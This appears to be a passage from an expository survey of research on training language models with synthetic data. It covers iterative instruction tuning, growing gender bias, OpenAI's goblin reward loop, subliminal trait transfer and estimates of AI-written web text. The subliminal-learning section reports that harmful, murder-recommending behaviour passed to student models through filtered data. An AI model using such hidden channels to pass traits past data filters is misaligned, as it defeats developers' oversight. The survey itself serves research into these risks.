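The experiments described so far generate data only once. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model writes its own instructions over several rounds. They chose reasoning questions, which have right answers, and had GPT-5 mini check and correct the answers. The model being trained still wrote the questions, and checking the answers does not show whether the set of questions is too narrow. They accumulated data across rounds and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model in each round.

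To see which skills changed, they used the DINA model from educational testing. A language model listed the skills each question needs. DINA assumes that a test-taker with all of those skills answers correctly 90 percent of the time, and one who lacks at least one of them 10 percent of the time. Suppose a question about a train timetable needs arithmetic and scheduling, and other answers have shown that the tested model can do arithmetic. A wrong answer then multiplies the odds that the tested model lacks the scheduling skill by nine.

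On GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, Llama 3 8B improved at some skills it was already good at, such as handling data and money, but got worse at some of its weak ones, including algebra and scheduling. Luo and colleagues call this a polarization of competence. Without guidance, a model tends to write questions of the kind it already handles well, so each round adds more practice in the skills that need it least.

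The size of these changes is hard to judge because a small fall in accuracy can look like the loss of a skill. The scoring assumes that a model has a 90 percent chance of answering a question correctly if it has the required skill and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. Under that assumption, if a model's right answers on 100 questions that depend on a single skill fell from 52 to 48, its estimated chance of having the skill would fall from almost 100 percent to almost zero. Luo and colleagues describe the scores as a structured heuristic rather than calibrated measurements.

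Their remedy, KITE, changes how the model writes and selects questions:

1. The DINA model identifies weak skills, and the language model writes questions that target them.
2. While it writes, the sampler multiplies each token's probability by its rank to the power 0.75 and rescales the results. Probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent become about 84, 14 and 2.
3. The model answers each of 2,000 candidate questions ten times. KITE drops the fifth of the questions on which the answers vary least and the fifth on which they vary most, and takes 500 from the rest.
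4. GPT-5 mini supplies verified answers, and the 500 questions join the training set.

The third step is meant to find questions at the edge of the model's ability. It measures the variation among ten answers with a score related to the Vendi score, but it scales the distances between those answers by their median distance. Ten paraphrases of one answer can therefore score as high as ten conflicting answers, so the filter may be cruder than intended.

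Luo and colleagues use linear regression to explain why the second step should help. The expected error is proportional to the sum, over all directions in the data, of the variance at test time divided by the variance in training. Suppose two skills each have a variance of 1 at test time. If each also has a variance of 1 in training, the sum is 2. If the synthetic data has variances of 1.9 and 0.1, the sum is about 10.5, nearly all of it from the skill with the lower variance. Adding noise with a variance of 0.4 in each direction reduces the sum to about 2.4. The argument depends on the unusual examples getting correct labels, which the verifier is meant to ensure here.

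The table shows average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks after five rounds.

| Model | Before training | Human data only | With Self-Instruct data | With KITE data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 71.1 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.5 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 45.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 59.2 |

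Adding Self-Instruct data to the human data made every model worse than training on the human data alone, even though GPT-5 mini had checked the answers. KITE beat the human data by 0.7 to 1 point. These gains are small, and within the noise on the hardest benchmark, graduate science, but all five models gained. Targeting weak skills mattered most. Without it, Llama 3 8B scored 43.2, slightly below where it had started. In a longer run with Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy rose in each of nine rounds, but by less and less.

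Luo and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 mini's corrections are a form of distillation, but every method received them, so they do not explain why KITE did better. A bigger gap is that the researchers did not repeat the skill diagnosis on models trained with KITE, so it is not known whether algebra and scheduling improved along with the averages.

### Nurses, attorneys and professors

A model's average score can also hide a change in how it treats different groups of people. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this with professional biographies. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, trained on them and wrote more, for five rounds.

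The model wrote biographies in two ways. In one, it continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so about half of the text was synthetic. In the other, it saw three real examples and wrote a whole biography for a given profession. The researchers ran each version twice, once training the same model further in every round and once starting each round with a fresh copy.

After each round, the model read real biographies it had not trained on and chose between the person's profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession, the researchers subtracted its accuracy on women's biographies from its accuracy on men's. The table gives the square root of the average squared difference across the 28 professions. In every case this figure started at 13.2 percentage points, after one round of training on human biographies.

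| Further rounds | Human biographies again | Continuations, same model | Continuations, fresh copy | Whole biographies, same model | Whole biographies, fresh copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 17.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 14.2 | 15.6 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 18.3 | 13.9 | 19.7 |
| 5 | not run | 19.4 | 17.9 | 13.5 | 18.9 |

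All 20 figures for synthetic data are above the starting point and all four for repeated human data are below it, which is good evidence that training on the generated biographies widened the gap. But the gap did not grow steadily. In one of the four versions, it almost returned to its starting point, while the model's accuracy at naming professions fell from 80 to 72 percent. A model that gets worse at telling professions apart may also treat men and women more alike.

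Some of the changes follow familiar stereotypes. When the same model kept training on continuations, its accuracy gap between male and female attorneys grew from 20 to 49 points in men's favour. The alternative answer was paralegal, so the model was mistaking many more of the women for paralegals. Men are only about 9 percent of the nurses in the test data, and the model's accuracy on them fell from 9 points below its accuracy on female nurses to 43 points below after five rounds. However, the gaps for individual professions changed erratically. The attorney gap vanished in one version and reached 50 points in another.

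Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before ordinary measures show any damage. The first round supports this, since the gap widened in all four versions while scores on the MMLU exam hardly moved. Perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 over five rounds of continuations, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training data, which is misleading here, as it was in the story experiment. After four more rounds, the MMLU score had dropped from 42.1 to 33.8 with continuations and to 34.6 with human biographies alone, so most of that loss came from training repeatedly on short biographies.

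Other tests of bias were less consistent. One measure of how differently the model treats gendered phrases doubled over five rounds of continuations. The share of sentence pairs in which it preferred the stereotypical version rose from 57.8 to 61.3 percent in the first round but had fallen to 55.6 percent by the last.

One real biography described a dietitian who had studied Mediterranean food in Italy, taught Pilates and raised four children. Given only the opening, the model in its third round left out these details and invented a clinical career at a series of American hospitals, with interests in obesity, hypertension and diabetes. Such continuations keep the profession and usually the sex of the person, since the real opening often states both. The number of male nurses in the data may therefore have changed little, but their biographies may have come to read less like those of nurses.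 Including equal numbers of biographies for each profession could not prevent that. Proskurina and colleagues did not test whether asking for particular kinds of people within a profession would prevent it.

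## Model output that returns to training unplanned

In the experiments so far, researchers chose to train on synthetic data. Model output can also enter training unplanned, when a company reuses old responses or a web crawl collects pages that a chatbot wrote. In April 2026, OpenAI described a case of reused responses, after its models had been mentioning goblins for months.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) starts with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, and it was not alarmed by the increases at the time.

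The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, a few months later. OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a setting that told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

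The instruction to be playful could explain some of this. To look for other causes, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that did not. One reward stood out. It was meant to encourage the Nerdy personality, and in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets it gave higher scores to the responses with creatures. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present. But as creature words became more common with the instruction, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. (The same proportion can still be a small number. A rate that goes from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 has grown as fast as one that goes from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100.)

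OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a creature word.
3. The model uses the word more often in its attempts at training tasks.
4. Some of those attempts become fine-tuning examples.
5. The model becomes still more likely to use the word.

A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

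OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the request.

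### How much the reuse added

For the first half of its loop, OpenAI measured that the reward favoured the words and that the model used them more as training went on. For the second half, it found the words in the fine-tuning data but does not report training a model without those examples, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the examples increased the model's use of the words.

The spread to ordinary responses could have happened without any reuse of data. The same parameters produce the Nerdy responses and all the others, so a change that the reward causes in one can easily appear in the others. The rise in GPT-5.5 looks like better evidence for reuse, since that model never had the Nerdy personality. But its training began before OpenAI found the faulty reward, and OpenAI does not say whether the reward was still in use.

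Either way, the habit began with the reward, which was supposed to improve the output. Recursive training without selection tends to lose rare words, as the counting model of Wikipedia-style collapse did, but here a rare word became common because the reward kept favoring it. This is closer to what Yi and colleagues found with an imperfect verifier, where the model ended up at the verifier's position whatever the original data had been.

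OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained after the fixes. A word filter should work well on mentions of goblins, which are easy to find, but it is less clear how much it would help with a habit that isn't tied to particular words.

### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a student model can acquire a preference of the model that generated its training data, even when the data never refers to that preference. *Nature* published the finished study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

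The main experiment in "Subliminal Learning" used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The researchers told the model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything except numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest, without the instruction about owls. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Numbers from a model with no such instruction, or from one told to love a different animal, had no similar effect.

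Cloud and colleagues found the same with short Python programs. They also tested a worse trait by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which is known to make a model give hostile or harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They had this model write out solutions to school arithmetic problems, then removed every solution with a wrong answer and anything that hinted at malice. Student models trained on the rest gave harmful answers to neutral questions about 8 percent of the time, against less than 1 percent for the controls, and some recommended murder. Checking solutions against an answer key, which works well against bad arithmetic, did not stop the trait from passing to the student models.

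A model can pick up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output partly because it uses the same parameters for everything. Imagine a model with two parameters, a and b. Its tendency to name owls depends on a + b, and a quirk in the numbers it writes depends on b alone. Training it to name owls more often raises both parameters by 0.1, which also changes its numbers. A copy of the original model that learns to match those numbers has to raise b by 0.1, so its tendency to name owls rises half as much as the first model's did. A model in which the quirk depends on a parameter unrelated to owls could match the numbers without becoming more likely to name owls.

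Cloud and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose the generator and the student start from the same parameters, and training moves the generator by a small step Δ. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in the model's outputs, on whatever data the student will see, for a small change in each parameter. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the generator's, its first step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the two steps is then

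Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which cannot be negative. A small enough step of imitation, on any data, never takes the student away from what the generator had learned, and nearly always takes it closer. The theorem is about generators that training has changed. In the owl experiment only the instructions differed, so there it suggests an explanation without strictly supplying one.

The theorem also requires the generator and student to share a starting point, and the experimental results were mostly consistent with this. Students built on a different model from the generator did not pick up its preference, except with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same parameters.

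Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a student model can sometimes pick up a generator's preference even when the two had different starting parameters. They used small open models available with different starting parameters and different orderings of the training text. When generator and student were the same model, 97 percent of the students became more likely than any control student to name the generator's preferred animal, typically by 35 percentage points. When both the starting parameters and the ordering differed, 19 percent did, typically by less than one point.

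To look for the signal in the numbers themselves, they also replaced the generator's numbers with random ones, preserving only how often each number had appeared at the start of the generator's responses. These random lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect in models of 160 million parameters, and 5 to 36 percent in models of about a billion. Some of the signal is therefore fairly crude, and a developer could find it by counting how often numbers appear, given a similar model without the preference to compare with.

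### Faithful paraphrases

Rewritten text is more ordinary training data than lists of numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal, then had it paraphrase a thousand plain sentences on subjects such as microscopes. They kept only paraphrases that a second model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness, and removed any with words connected to the animal. A third model checked a sample of the paraphrases that passed and rejected only about 2 percent.

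A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano then trained on 10,000 of the paraphrases. The table shows how much more often it named the animal than a student trained on paraphrases from a model with no instruction.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences insulting the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (could be chance) | not run |
| Elephant | +2.6 | not run |
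| Wolf | +2.1 | not run |

The surprising results are in the right-hand column. A model told to love dolphins faithfully paraphrased sentences that called them vicious bullies, and student models trained on those paraphrases showed nearly as strong a preference for dolphins as those trained on text about microscopes.

The effect was large for only two of the five animals, and Gisler and colleagues ran the second test only on those two. When they read the paraphrases of insults that the third model had flagged, they found nine in which the animal-loving model had softened or reversed the meaning. They did not have people check all the paraphrases, so other slight changes of meaning may remain. They also tested only one model, which served as both generator and student. The large rewriting projects described earlier mostly used a generator unrelated to the student and trained the student from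 scratch, so the effect should be small there. The effect is more of a concern when a developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of a model on the output of an already fine-tuned copy. Zelikman and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both did this with mathematical solutions, for good reasons unrelated to hidden preferences.

### Whether the effect depends on one method

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a shortcut for fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a model's weight matrices unchanged and adds to each a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. The rank is the number of columns in B, and a low rank limits the correction to a few directions. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 lists of numbers. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank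 64. Both faded at higher ranks, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter.

The effect also depended on context. One student, trained with Qwen's standard system prompt, named the wolf 50.4 percent of the time with that prompt and 12.9 percent without it, not far above the untrained model's 8.9 percent. Switching off the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

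Later work has contradicted the claim about LoRA. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) noted that Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need larger ones. When the learning rate was tuned for each rank, the preference transferred best at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 lists, a rank-1 student named the cat 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 different lists, the preference also transferred strongly under full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer under full fine-tuning, in a much smaller model.

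Feng, Springer and colleagues think a student picks up more of a hidden preference, here for cats, when it has less freedom to memorise. A student can memorise 10,000 lists, and forty passes over them gave the higher-rank students less of the preference than two passes over 25,800. With half a million lists, memorising becomes harder than learning the general tendency behind them, which includes the preference for cats. Penalties on large parameters, a standard precaution against memorising, also strengthened the transfer. If the researchers are right, a developer who generates fresh synthetic text instead of repeating the old makes a hidden preference more likely to transfer. But they chose the learning rates that produced the strongest transfer among students that still wrote sensibly, so their results are closer to a worst case than to what a developer would usually see.

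The experiments do not overturn the separate finding about sensitivity to context. Most of the evidence concerns favourite animals, and Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues regard the simplicity of the traits as a limitation. Nobody has shown that a quirk like the goblins spread this way. The experiments do establish that even a strict filter on the text can miss something that a student model will learn from it. Recording which model wrote each example, and testing that model, would catch some of what the filter misses.

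### How much of the web models have written

A company can keep records of its own data, but web pages seldom come with a record of who or what wrote them, so researchers have to estimate how much of the text came from language models.

For the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used snapshots from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the public web about once a month. They took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They then scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI) with Open Pangram, a language model trained to recognise AI writing. They counted pages that scored 0.2 or more, so the total includes pages that people wrote and a model heavily edited.

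In July 2026, 10 percent of the web pages were counted as model-written. That figure includes many old pages, and the share was 35 percent among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Only 10 to 15 percent of pages have a publication date in their code, so the 35 percent figure comes from a much smaller group that may not be typical.

Recent pages also used em dashes, and words that models favour such as "delve" and "testament", about twice as often as pages from 2023. Some of the increase may come from people who have picked up these habits themselves.

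Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used the same archive but reached a much higher figure. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots between 2019 and 2026, used a second detector on the English pages, and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited, and that this share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year since.

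Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, counted only new sites, using the Internet Archive.

| Study | Pages | Share written or edited by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
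| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, by mid-2025 | about 35% |

The first and fourth rows are hard to reconcile, since both describe English pages in the same archive a month apart. Correcting for errors accounts for little of the difference. If a share p of pages contains AI text, and a detector catches a share s of those pages and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share it flags is ps + (1 − p)f. Rearranged, that gives

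p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f).

Open Pangram flagged about 1 percent of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, and it caught 72.5 percent of fully AI-written English text in the tests that Visokay and colleagues used. Adjusting for those error rates raises Pew's estimate from 10 percent to only about 13. The two teams also set different thresholds. Visokay and colleagues' version flagged 4.5 percent of English pages from before 2022, which suggests that it was much more likely to label a page AI-written. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters. It isn't clear which of these choices matters most, so together the two studies support only a rough estimate of between a tenth and a third of English pages.

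### Mistakes that detectors make

Detectors come in two main kinds. Open Pangram was trained on labelled examples. Binoculars, the second detector that Visokay and colleagues used, flags text that is unusually predictable to a pair of language models, and was not trained on examples of AI writing. Predictability doesn't reliably separate human from AI writing, so both kinds flag some human text and miss some AI text.

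In the tests, Open Pangram caught 36 percent of AI text in languages other than English, half its rate in English. A newer commercial model from the same company caught 71 percent of the same texts. On real pages from before 2022, which almost certainly had human authors, Open Pangram flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, apparently because of page templates.

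Pew Research Center compared Open Pangram with a commercial version on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed on 96 percent. But people wrote most of the pages, so two detectors that flagged pages at random, at the same rates as these two, would agree on about 90 percent.

These errors matter more to a developer who wants to delete AI pages than to a researcher who wants to count them, because the researcher can correct the count afterwards. Of 1,000 English-only pages, 328 contain AI text by Visokay and colleagues' estimate. Open Pangram would remove about 238 of those, along with about 30 human pages. This would reduce the AI share from 33 percent to about 12 percent, a useful improvement for a modest loss of human pages.

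The estimated AI share of bilingual pages is about 20 percent. If the detector catches AI text in those pages as well as it does in English, filtering 1,000 of them would remove about 227 human pages and only about 146 AI ones, in a part of the web where human writing is probably already scarce.

### Older text and better-connected sites

A more reliable method is to use text from before the problem existed. Common Crawl has kept its snapshots since 2008, and a page in a snapshot from 2021 cannot have come from ChatGPT. Two of the collections in the rewriting experiments are protected in this way, since C4 comes from a crawl of April 2019 and DCLM from crawls made before 2023. Older books are safe for the same reason.

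The date of the snapshot matters because few pages have a publication date. A page that first appears in a 2026 crawl may be ten years old, but a developer often can't tell. An old snapshot contains nothing about later events and never grows. A developer who relied on it entirely would soon be limited by the amount of data, and would go back to repeating or rephrasing the same text.

Another option is to favour sites that are less likely to publish AI text. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many well-linked sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6 percent of pages in the top group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5 percent of pages in the bottom group. The share was about 6 percent on .edu and .gov sites and 29.5 percent on .com sites.

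But the two lowest groups hold 70 percent of all pages. They include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. Nearly three quarters of the pages in these groups are still free of AI text, and they contain much of what is rare on the web. Dropping these groups to avoid synthetic text would be more certain to remove rare material from the training data than leaving the synthetic text in.

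Ordinary quality filters may not help either. In the REWIRE experiments, a classifier that judged the quality of web text often favored a model's rewrite of a page that the usual filter would have rejected. A filter with the same bias could let through AI-written pages at a higher rate than human-written ones.

### Damage to models in use

None of these studies links AI text on the web to damage in a deployed model. Bestvater, Visokay, Dolezal and their colleagues classified web pages but did not train models on them. Visokay and colleagues expect that future models could write less like people and more like earlier models. Dolezal and colleagues say their 35 percent figure makes model collapse an "empirical concern" rather than a theoretical risk, but they measured only exposure to AI text.

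They also looked for narrowing in the pages themselves. Sites that their detector classed as AI-written or AI-assisted were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than the other sites were, although similarity was low in both groups (0.070 against 0.053, where identical texts score 1). Months with more AI text also had less variety of meaning. They found no statistically significant decline in variety of style or in factual accuracy. In the recursive experiments of Guo, Shang and colleagues, by contrast, variety of wording fell while variety of meaning held up. The two studies used different measures, and the experiments used one model and no human editors, while the web has many of both. With only 33 monthly samples, the web study could also have missed a real change in style.

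Researchers could look for damage by training the same model twice on a recent crawl, once with the flagged pages and once with other human-written pages in their place, since a smaller data set also does harm. The loss on human text might hardly rise, because old human pages stay on the web while synthetic ones pile up beside them, as in the accumulation experiments. Researchers would do better to look for narrowing in the text written by the model trained with the flagged pages.
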